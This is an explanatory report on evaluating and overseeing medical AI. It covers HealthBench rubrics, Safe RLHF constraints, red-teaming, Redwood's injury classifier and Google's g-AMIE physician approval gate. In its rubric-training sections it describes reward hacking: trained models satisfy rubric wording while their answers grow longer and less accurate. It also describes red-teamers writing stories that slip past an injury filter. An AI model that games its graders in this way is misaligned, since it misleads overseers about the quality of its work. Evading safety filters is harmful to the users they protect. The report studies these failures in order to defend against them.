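HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a separate rubric for every conversation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and the benchmark contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. The conversations came partly from models and partly from people trying to provoke bad answers. A typical conversation has 11 criteria, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

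*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the data OpenAI collected to check that grader. The data include 60,896 verdicts by 186 of the physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. GPT-4.1's F1 score, averaged over "met" and "not met", was 0.709. The physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, and a grader that always did so would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, and physicians agreed with each other in the same range.

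The grader is therefore roughly as reliable as a second physician, which is less reliable than it sounds. The check also covered only 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations, so it provides little evidence about how well GPT-4.1 applies the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual cases.

Its successor, HealthBench Professional (2026), tests how well models answer clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations across 26 specialties. At least three physicians reviewed each task, according to a third-party summary, OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the benchmark adjusts scores for length because longer answers can score better by mentioning more things.

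Answers written by physicians scored 43.7 out of 100, and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. The model's answers may be better, but a rubric may also give marks for stating things that a busy physician leaves out because a colleague would take them for granted. The totals can't distinguish these explanations. *MDIA* notes the possible conflict of interest when the company that sells a model also issues the benchmark.

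### Errors that leave the score unchanged

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rubrics detect medical errors. They had OpenAI's model o3 answer questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark. Another model then inserted a single error into each answer and left the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 kinds, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented studies. Twelve clinical reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, reviewed 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

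On all three benchmarks, the original answer and the version with the error most often tied. If a tie counts as half a win, the original won 59.9% of the time on HealthBench, where chance would be 50%. On HealthBench Professional it was close to chance, possibly because the questions had only 2.16 criteria on average, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench. In one example, a hundredfold overdose did not appreciably change the score. Wrong doses and numerical thresholds were among the errors that reviewers most clearly considered serious, and also among those that the rubrics detected worst.

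Physicians can write "recommends paracetamol" in advance, but they can't list every wrong number that a model might attach to it, and a veto doesn't help with an error that no criterion mentions. Farrow and colleagues had more success when they added criteria for known kinds of error, or checked each claim in an answer against search results. In 380 pairs that had tied, the search method flagged the planted error about 78% of the time, but it also flagged something in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been correct, since nobody had verified the originals, but an expert would still have to look at all of them.

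### Training on the scores

Training that relies on rubrics will miss any dangerous errors that the rubrics miss. *Rubrics as Rewards*, which focuses on medicine and science, is the best-known demonstration of such training. Gunjal and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, write 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubrics. Other language models wrote most of the rubrics, deriving 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer.

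To find out what the experts contributed, the researchers also trained the model on rubrics written by HealthBench's physicians, and tested each version on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out of training.

| What guided the training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
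| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics were no better than rubrics a model derived from good reference answers. Expert knowledge seems to help, but it can come from the reference answers as well as from the rubric criteria.

Pitfall criteria may be an exception. Removing them from the model-written rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that predicting the most important mistakes is hard for a model and often takes human intuition and expertise. If so, developers with little expert time should spend it on the criteria that describe dangerous answers. But the experiment doesn't establish this, because it measured overall quality, which a rare hazard barely affects.

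GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training scores and graded the study's main comparisons, so Ziegler and colleagues' warning about evaluating a model with the raters who trained it applies here too.

### Clinicians and ChatGPT's most sensitive conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that clinicians had helped it change how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. Because such conversations are rare, OpenAI also tested the model on deliberately difficult ones.

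OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad responses, and used them to train and evaluate the model. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's definitions and policies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors took part in the wider project. Some wrote ideal responses, some analysed or rated the model's responses, and others gave general advice.

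Psychiatrists and psychologists then reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new version of GPT-5 and from earlier models. The table shows their results beside those of OpenAI's automated tests.

| Kind of conversation | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o | Automated test: GPT-5 before the update | Automated test: GPT-5 after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 39% | 27% acceptable | 92% acceptable |
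| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% acceptable | 91% acceptable |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% acceptable | 97% acceptable |

On severe symptoms, failures fell from 73% to 8% in the automated test, a reduction of almost 90%, while the clinicians found a reduction of 39%. These figures don't contradict each other, because they compare the new model with different earlier models. But the clinicians' figure is better evidence, because the automated test applies the same guides that shaped the training. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also explains that the company built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old model was bound to do poorly and almost any change would have looked like progress.

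Clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If they approved half the responses, 74% agreement would give a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.5, but if they approved four-fifths, kappa would be less than 0.2. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the approval rate or the number of undesired responses that remained, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to about 30% or from 10% to about 6%. It also omits whether the clinicians knew which model had written each response. The improvement is probably real, since clinicians found it in all three kinds of conversation. But OpenAI evaluated only the responses, not their effects on the people who read them.

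### Whose medicine is in the rubric?

Experts disagree, so a rubric may impose one school of thought on every user. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases that more than one of them judged, which corresponds to a kappa of just under 0.4. The rate was higher, at 25.8%, for criteria about emergency referrals, where a wrong answer could be fatal.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians explain only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explain 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depends on the particular case or is noise. Replacing a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians would therefore barely reduce disagreement. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of a split, but real medical uncertainty did not raise them. Developers can reduce disagreement by supplying the missing facts, but only a little,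 because missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation.

This reply answers only part of the objection, because the physicians in the study applied criteria that others had already settled. The study can't show whether other doctors would have chosen different criteria, though they might well have. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each, exists partly because HealthBench doesn't cover Chinese guidelines. An answer that is sound under one country's guidelines could lose marks under another's.

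A rubric at least makes such choices visible. When raters compare pairs of answers instead, a reward model learns their shared preferences as parameters that nobody can read. A doctor who disagrees with a written criterion can point to it, and the developer can note which guideline it came from or use a different version in another country.

Disagreement matters most for vetoes, because a disputed veto leaves one side with no influence. Farrow and colleagues' reviewers agreed on 69% of the pairs, and on 84% when four kinds of error were excluded, including overconfidence and sending patients to hospital unnecessarily. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and thresholds, so these are good candidates for vetoes if the developer can detect them more reliably than with today's rubrics. The developer can give disputed criteria ordinary weights or send those cases to a person.

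### Satisfying the wording

A model can also learn to score higher on the criteria while its answers get no better, or even get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained two copies of a model on medical questions, one graded by GPT-4o-mini and the other by a stronger grader. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that each copy had just begun to satisfy, according to its grader, and had three stronger models check them. The share that all three judged unmet rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger grader. Often a criterion had two requirements and the grader gave credit when only one was met, so experts would do well to avoid criteria with "and" in them.

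A better grader didn't solve the problem. When the three models were given the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues think the likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% for avoiding something or being correct. HealthBench's split is less lopsided, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

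*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes worse answers to the way rubric points are added up. The researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the case-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which is that the answer not bury the advice to see a doctor.

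The researchers observed the incentive without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the score changed, first when adding up the points for each criterion and then when using their own method. Their method puts related criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit if it applies.

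| Edit to the answer | Change in score, ordinary addition | Change in score, groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Name a medical item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Harmless rewording changed the scores by about one point, so under ordinary addition, deleting the most important advice did not measurably lower the answer's score. After training with groups and failure clauses, the model scored 36.8 on the consensus criteria and 35.0 on the case-specific ones. Both scores are higher than with ordinary addition, but the first is well below the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model gave cautious answers that left out much of what the case-specific criteria required, so neither model is clearly better. A language model did all the grading, and clinicians might have given different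 scores.

Other researchers change the rubric instead. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria during training so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. For a safety-critical objective, the vetoes should presumably always stay in. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training starts, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria against exploits and treats them as vetoes.

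All of these methods need an independent measure of quality. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* detected the decline because it kept one set of physicians' criteria out of training. A developer who trains on every criterion the experts wrote might see only the rising score unless experts also read the answers.

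## Training against rare and severe failures

A veto in a rubric affects training only when an answer triggers it, which seldom happens if dangerous answers are rare. Developers mainly respond either by making safety a limit that the model must respect however helpful it becomes, or by paying people to search for dangerous answers so that the model has more examples to learn from.

### Separate verdicts on helpfulness and harm

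Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, were to their knowledge the first to combine RLHF with an explicit safety limit. Their raters first judged whether each answer was safe, meaning it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, self-harm and privacy violations. They then compared answers to the same question separately for helpfulness and harm. An answer that clearly explains how to commit a crime would win on helpfulness but lose on harm.

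*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, instructs raters to ignore safety when they score helpfulness from 0 to 3. A bare refusal gets 0, and a detailed answer gets a high score even if it raises ethical concerns. Many experts would find it unnatural to call a dangerous answer helpful, but the two qualities are scored separately because raters who give a single verdict must each decide privately how much clarity makes up for how much danger. In a comparison by Dai and colleagues, raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall verdict.

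The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, R. The harm comparisons train a cost model, C, which gives more harmful answers higher numbers. Its loss for a pair of answers also uses the safety labels:

loss = −ln σ(C of worse answer − C of better answer) − ln σ(s × C of worse answer) − ln σ(s × C of better answer)

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), and s is +1 for an answer that raters labelled unsafe and −1 for one they labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which uses only the difference between the two costs and so can't be used to set a limit on either one. The other two terms fix the zero point, so that a cost above zero means the answer is probably unsafe. For example, an answer labelled unsafe adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2, and 2.13 if its cost is −2.

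### A penalty that adjusts itself

With both models in place, the developer trains the generative model, which this literature calls the policy, to solve a constrained problem:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

E stands for the average over questions and the policy's answers, and d is the limit. The usual method is to turn the limit into a penalty, which gives an expression known as the Lagrangian:

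L = E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d)

Training adjusts the policy to increase L and adjusts the multiplier λ, which can't be negative, to decrease L. When λ is 2, an answer needs two extra points of helpfulness to offset one extra point of cost. λ rises when the average cost is above d, which puts more weight on avoiding harm, and falls when the average cost is below d, which puts more weight on helpfulness.

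Dai and colleagues updated the multiplier like this (they write d with the opposite sign):

ln λ(new) = ln λ(old) + α × λ(old) × (average cost − d)

The last two rounds of training used a limit of −3 on the average cost and a step size α of 0.04. If the adjustable weight λ is 1 and the average cost is 2, the policy is five points over the limit, and λ rises to about 1.22. If the average cost is −8 instead, λ falls to about 0.82. In comparison runs, λ stayed fixed at one of seven values between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high values improved one objective at the expense of the other, and GPT-4, which judged the results, rated even the moderate values below the adjustable weight.

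An adjustable penalty weight, λ, can overshoot. While λ is high, the policy grows cautious, which brings λ down, and the policy may then exceed the limit again. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes updates that dampen these swings. It points out that the developer deploys the last version of the policy, so a guarantee that doesn't cover that version is often not enough. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. Other researchers want to reduce the computing the method needs. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that training three models takes too much memory and computing, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the policy's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.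 *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the original formulation the standard objective for constrained RLHF.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of their method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. On their own evaluation questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found the final model more helpful than the original.

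Many of the questions were designed to provoke harmful answers, so the 2.45% is not a failure rate for ordinary use. The crowdworkers who helped train the model also labelled its final answers, which is a long-standing concern in evaluation. The researchers selected these 70 people from about 200 candidates for their English and their agreement with the researchers' answer keys. They could recognise hate speech, but most would probably miss a wrong dose for a child. Pharmacists could replace them without any change to the mathematics, but the study doesn't test how well that would work.

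The cost model was also far too inaccurate to detect rare dangerous answers reliably. By the third round, it misclassified about one answer in seven as safe or unsafe. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, nearly everything such a model flags will be a false alarm.

### How an average hides a catastrophe

Dai and colleagues originally wanted the cost of every answer to be at most zero. They limited the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible answer is safe. This compromise matters in safety-critical work because a model can meet the average limit and still give some unsafe answers.

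Suppose that, for the two pharmacy models, a safe answer has a cost of −5, a dangerous one has a cost of 20, and the limit on the average cost is −3. Model A, which gives one dangerous answer in 10,000, averages −4.9975. Model B, which gives one in 1,000, averages −4.975. Both pass easily, and a model that gave dangerous answers 8% of the time would still pass. If that model's safe answers were even more cautious, with a cost of −10 each, it could give dangerous answers 23% of the time and pass.

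Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They found it in the published Safe RLHF model, whose average cost was −12.5 on a set of test questions even though 9.4% of its answers had costs above zero.

A developer could avoid the problem by scoring each answer 1 if it is dangerous and 0 otherwise. The average score would then be the rate of dangerous answers, and a limit of 0.0001 would allow one in 10,000. But by the rule of three, confirming that a model meets this limit takes 30,000 trials without a dangerous answer, and the scoring would have to be almost error-free.

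### Limits on each answer

Peng and colleagues return to the goal of making every answer safe. They replace C in the penalty with the larger of C and zero, so a very safe answer no longer offsets a dangerous one. For the pharmacy's model B, the average penalty becomes 0.001 × 20, or 0.02, and overly cautious answers elsewhere can't reduce it. In each batch, training improves only helpfulness for answers the cost model classifies as safe, and trades off helpfulness against C for the rest. The penalty's weight, λ, never falls, and it keeps rising, up to a ceiling, as long as any answers in the batches are unsafe.

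The table shows the results for Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 and the cost model judged mostly different questions, so the two right-hand columns are not directly comparable.

| Training | Average cost | Safe answers, by the cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Penalty on each unsafe answer | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

Compared with Safe RLHF, the average cost barely changed, but the share of answers that the cost model rated unsafe fell by more than half, as would be expected if compensation had been a real problem. GPT-4 also rated fewer answers unsafe, which is better evidence because GPT-4 played no part in the training. Its verdicts suggest that more than a quarter of the answers to these difficult questions were still unsafe, so the method apparently fell short of its aim of making every answer safe. The penalty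 can't act on a failure that never appears in a training batch, or on a dangerous answer that the cost model scores below zero.

### Limits on the tail

A less strict option is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 99% level is the average cost of the worst 1% of answers. For model B, the worst ten answers in 1,000 are one dangerous answer and nine safe ones, so the CVaR is (20 − 45) / 10, or −2.5. This exceeds the limit of −3, which model B's overall average met. Model A's worst 100 answers in 10,000 average −4.75, so it still passes.

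The tail has to be about as small as the fraction of answers that are dangerous. If the developer used the worst 5%, model B would score −4.5 and pass again. But a small tail is hard to estimate, because a batch of 500 answers contains only five from the worst 1%, and probably no dangerous ones from either model.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. It ranks the new model's answers and the starting model's answers separately, from least to most harmful, and compares their costs at each rank. Ideally, the new model's cost is lower at every rank. The training constraint adds up the improvements over all ranks, and a weighting can make it count only the most harmful ranks, as CVaR does. Ranks where the new model is worse don't reduce the sum. With equal weights, a big improvement among harmless answers could therefore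 satisfy the constraint even if the most harmful answers got worse, though Chittepu and colleagues report that such reversals typically shrink during training.

The version with CVaR weights produced 97% safe answers, against 93% for Safe RLHF, according to the same cost model used in training. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its worst answers had lower costs. Its answers were also less helpful by the reward model's scores. A hospital might accept that trade-off. Three other weightings reached about 96%, while the remaining three were about level with Safe RLHF or worse. On harmful requests from a separate benchmark, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version's answer safer 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF's safer 24.9% of the time, with ties in the rest. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the advantage may not carry over to new kinds of question.

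Someone still has to choose how cautious the model should be. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the level of caution an input, so a hospital could set the same model to be more cautious than a bookshop would. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses the uncertainty of testing. It accepts a trained model only if a test on fresh data shows with high probability that the model's average harm score stays within a limit. The limit still applies only to the average, and the scores still come from a model of what raters consider harmful.

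### Paying people to search

All of these constraints require examples of severe failure, at least to train the cost model to recognize it. Ordinary use produces few examples, so developers also hire people to look for them, a practice called red-teaming.

In the pharmacy, a pharmacist would spend her day looking for questions that lead the model to recommend something dangerous. When she finds one, a colleague checks that the answer really is dangerous. The developer adds the answer to the training data with its label, perhaps with a corrected answer, and retrains the model. She then has to start again with the new model, because the old questions may no longer work. The training data should also include harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse every question about children's medicines.

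Dai and colleagues used this cycle alongside their safety limit. From the second round on, members of the research team attacked the latest version of the model and added the successful questions to the training set. Dai and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported using questions from red-teaming in RLHF.

### Redwood's injury filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is still the most informative test of the cycle. A language model was given three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character. A missed injury served as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophic failure.

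The team hired contractors through two online labour services. No special expertise was necessary, since almost anyone can recognise an injury in a story. After training a first classifier on about 166,000 labelled examples, the team improved it in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote stories with injuries that the classifier missed.
- GPT-3 paraphrased those stories to produce more examples.
- Contractors used a tool that suggested changes to the wording of a story.

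People labelled all the new examples before the classifier learned from them. This was necessary because 38% of the training examples from the rewriting tool did not count as injurious.

The researchers then measured how long contractors needed to find a new failure. They also tested each classifier on 100,033 randomly chosen examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury.

| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
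|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in the random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless examples blocked in the random test | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The search became about twice as hard, but the random test showed no improvement. The first classifier had missed only two injuries in that test, which left little room to improve. It missed so few because the researchers had made it extremely strict, blocking any sentence to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. This strictness had almost no downside, because the language model wrote another sentence whenever the classifier blocked a harmless one, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. A hospital can't assume that strictness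 will have so little downside, since a false alarm there may take up a doctor's time.

### Why the filter was still fragile

A few months later, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), which Ziegler posted under the name dmz, acknowledged that the team's first announcement had been too positive. The team had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. After the study, one researcher spent about 40 minutes using the rewriting tool to construct a story with an explicit and gruesome death. The classifier gave the story a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

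The instructions caused part of the problem. The contractors had to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping some injury in the story, so most wrote borderline cases, such as a passing hint that someone had been hurt the day before. Training on these cases did not prepare the classifier for gruesome deaths. Ziegler's post recommends rewarding contractors for the severity of the failures they find. For a medical model, this would mean paying more for a fatal dose than for a questionable one, and an expert would be needed to tell them apart.

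The team had also retrained the classifier only once while contractors were using the rewriting tool. Many contractors found a simple trick and repeated it. According to the post, much of the measured improvement probably came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of these attacks, without getting better at detecting injuries in general. Retraining after every small batch would have made each trick fail sooner and pushed the contractors to look for new ones.

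The project shows that search times can get longer while a classifier still has severe failures that a different person finds in under an hour. It doesn't show that the cycle fails, because the classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and a follow-up analysis found that it had not learned to fit the examples from the attacks. A larger model might have done better.

These lessons also apply to the expert red-teaming that developers describe in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. The number of experts is less informative than their specialties, how many hours they spent searching, and whether they tested the final model or an earlier version. For example, the clinicians who worked on OpenAI's 2025 update to ChatGPT had such varied roles that we can't infer from their number how much searching anyone did. It also matters what the developer changed in response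 to each finding, and whether the experts then attacked the changed model. If they didn't, the developer may have taught the model to handle only the examples the experts reported.

### When the search finds nothing

A version of the rule of three applies to searches too. Suppose a team of experts would find failures at a steady average rate. If they search for T hours and find none, we can be 95% confident that they need more than about T/3 hours per failure on average. So 300 hours without a failure supports the claim that similar experts using the same methods need at least 100 hours on average to find one. If the experts all use the same few tricks, the steady-rate assumption is wrong, and a more inventive attacker could need far fewer hours.

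Search time is also a poor measure of how often failures happen in ordinary use. Redwood's contractors could find a failure in the first classifier in 13 minutes, yet only two turned up among 100,033 random examples. Conversely, a model may resist determined attackers but occasionally fail on an ordinary question that no attacker thought to ask. Developers therefore need both adversarial tests and tests on random examples, especially because so many users ask questions every day.

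Newer methods try to combine the efficiency of a search with an estimate of frequency. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the change:

estimated risk = average of [h × (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)]

The average is over answers from the unsafe version, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and each of those is 10,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimated risk is 0.1 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. Finding one harmful answer by ordinary sampling would take about 100,000 attempts. But the estimate applies to one question, and it will usually be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the failures that matter.

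*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the choice of questions by searching for severe behaviour while tracking how probable each question is under a stated distribution. It found such behaviour in every model it tested. The meaning of the estimated rate depends largely on the distribution chosen. A rate for pharmacists' questions may be quite wrong for questions from frightened parents at night, and people who know the setting are best placed to say which questions will come up there. They are also needed to recognise failures, because neither method can count a dangerous dose that its judge labels safe.

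## Approval before release and the power to stop

Training makes dangerous outputs rarer, but no method described so far eliminates them, so many organisations also have a reviewer check outputs while the model is in use. An approval gate holds each output until the reviewer approves it, whereas stop authority lets outputs proceed unless the reviewer intervenes. The two arrangements might produce similar results if reviewers were always attentive and punctual, but they fail in different ways when reviewers are absent, fall behind or lose concentration.

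### Absent, late or inattentive

Suppose a clinic's chatbot writes 10,000 messages to patients, 100 of them dangerous. The reviewing physician is away for a tenth of the messages, and she spots 80% of the dangerous ones among the rest. If she must approve each message before it is sent, 10 dangerous messages wait in her queue, she catches 72, and 18 reach patients. If messages are sent unless she stops them, the 10 written in her absence also reach patients, for a total of 28. If she also reacts too late to a quarter of the 72 she spots, the total rises to 46, whereas with approval before release the same slowness would only delay messages.

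Waiting can also be dangerous. The queue holds 990 harmless messages along with the 10 dangerous ones, and one of the harmless messages may tell a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance. An approval gate is a safe default only when it is safe for nothing to happen, which is not the case for a car's emergency brake. When the physician returns, she may also rush through the backlog and review the messages less carefully.

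Inattention weakens both approval before release and the power to stop. The 18 dangerous messages that the expert reads without spotting the problem go out either way. Requiring approval at least forces her to act and leaves a record that she did. But if she approves everything out of habit, as people can with the permission prompts of coding agents, messages in effect go out by default.

Requiring approval before release suits actions that can wait and are hard to undo, such as a prescription. For actions that can't wait, the power to stop works better, provided the reviewer can notice a problem and react before the harm is done. Google has tried both arrangements with the same medical chatbot.

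### A gate between the interview and the advice

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is an experimental Google system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version called g-AMIE, for "guardrailed" AMIE. It may question patients but may not give them individual medical advice, which the paper defines as a diagnosis of the patient's condition or a recommendation about what that patient should do. A physician supplies both later and doesn't have to be present for the interview.

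In the interview, g-AMIE first takes a general history, then asks questions to narrow down the possible diagnoses, and finally summarises the information it has gathered so that the patient can correct it. Before the patient sees each reply, a separate component checks it for advice and, if necessary, rewrites it up to three times. g-AMIE then drafts a SOAP note, a standard medical format with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message explaining the diagnosis and plan to the patient.

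The physician reviews all this on a screen that Google calls the clinician cockpit. The transcript of the interview is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation. Ten outpatient physicians helped design the screen. All of them wanted the SOAP format and wanted to be able to read the transcript.

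The transcript matters a great deal for safety because without it the physician would have only the model's account of the patient. It is still weaker evidence than the scan a radiologist reads, because the questions came from g-AMIE and the transcript may omit a symptom they didn't cover.

It is not always clear what counts as "advice". Three medical students who labelled 1,309 turns of earlier AMIE conversations agreed 80% of the time. In one borderline case from the later trial, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful.

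### The trial with patient actors

Vedadi and colleagues had actors play patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor went through a scenario three times: with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians were barred from giving advice, as g-AMIE was, and wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then edited and approved the drafts without being told who had written them, and 19 others judged the results.

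| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Messages the overseeing physician agreed to send, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Favourable ratings for the overall result after oversight | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Appropriate decisions by the overseeing physician | 50.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |

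The first row shows how well the interviewers kept advice from patients until the overseeing physician had seen it. g-AMIE may have given advice in 6 of its 60 interviews, but the evaluators found no definite case. They found definite advice in 15% of interviews by the early-career physicians and 5% of those by the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. However, only one evaluator rated each interview, and people disagree about what counts as advice.

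g-AMIE's lead in overall quality says little about human clinicians in general. Nobody had trained them for this way of working, and physicians in particular learn to question a patient and form a diagnosis together. Text chat also favours a system that writes long, sympathetic replies at no cost. Google funded the study and employs nearly all of its authors.

### Did the physicians' edits help?

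The same pool of physicians oversaw all three groups, so g-AMIE's higher scores probably come from its drafts. The effects of editing support this explanation. Edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 g-AMIE scenarios (6.7%), reduced it in 13 (21.7%) and made no difference in 43. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 5% of the time. This is only weak evidence that editing did harm, but it gives no support to the idea that editing improved the diagnoses.

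The overseeing physicians, however, thought that about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed clinically important changes. The evaluators found that the message to the patient lacked appropriate edits in 43.3% of cases.

Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. The overseeing physicians had no training in the task, and some edited with billing or other doctors in mind, which the evaluators may not have valued. They often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis. A good draft also has more room to get worse than to get better. g-AMIE's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians' drafts and 63.3% for the others. Edits improved the human drafts more often than g-AMIE's, in 20% of scenarios for the early-career physicians and 16.7% for the others.

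A hospital would add an approval step mainly to catch the rare draft that could injure a patient, rather than to improve the average diagnosis. A test of 60 scenarios can't show much about how reliably physicians catch such drafts. Encouragingly, Vedadi and colleagues report that the physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or got wrong. Such errors could matter, as when g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

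Urgent cases are more worrying. In all three groups, the overseeing physicians often had to add an escalation, meaning an instruction to seek more urgent care. The evaluators found several plans that lacked a necessary escalation, but few that contained an unnecessary one. In interviews afterwards, physicians complained that the cockpit offered only two options, and said they wanted to be able to phone the patient, order tests or call an ambulance. A physician who spots an emergency at a gate needs a way to act immediately, and a message or a request for another appointment may be too slow. Actors played the patients, so the trial couldn't show what a delay would do to a real patient.

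### The 40% saving in time

Overseeing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full consultation by text. But the time for the full consultation comes from an earlier study of AMIE with different physicians, because the new trial had no group of physicians who consulted in the normal way. A consultation by text may also take longer than one in person.

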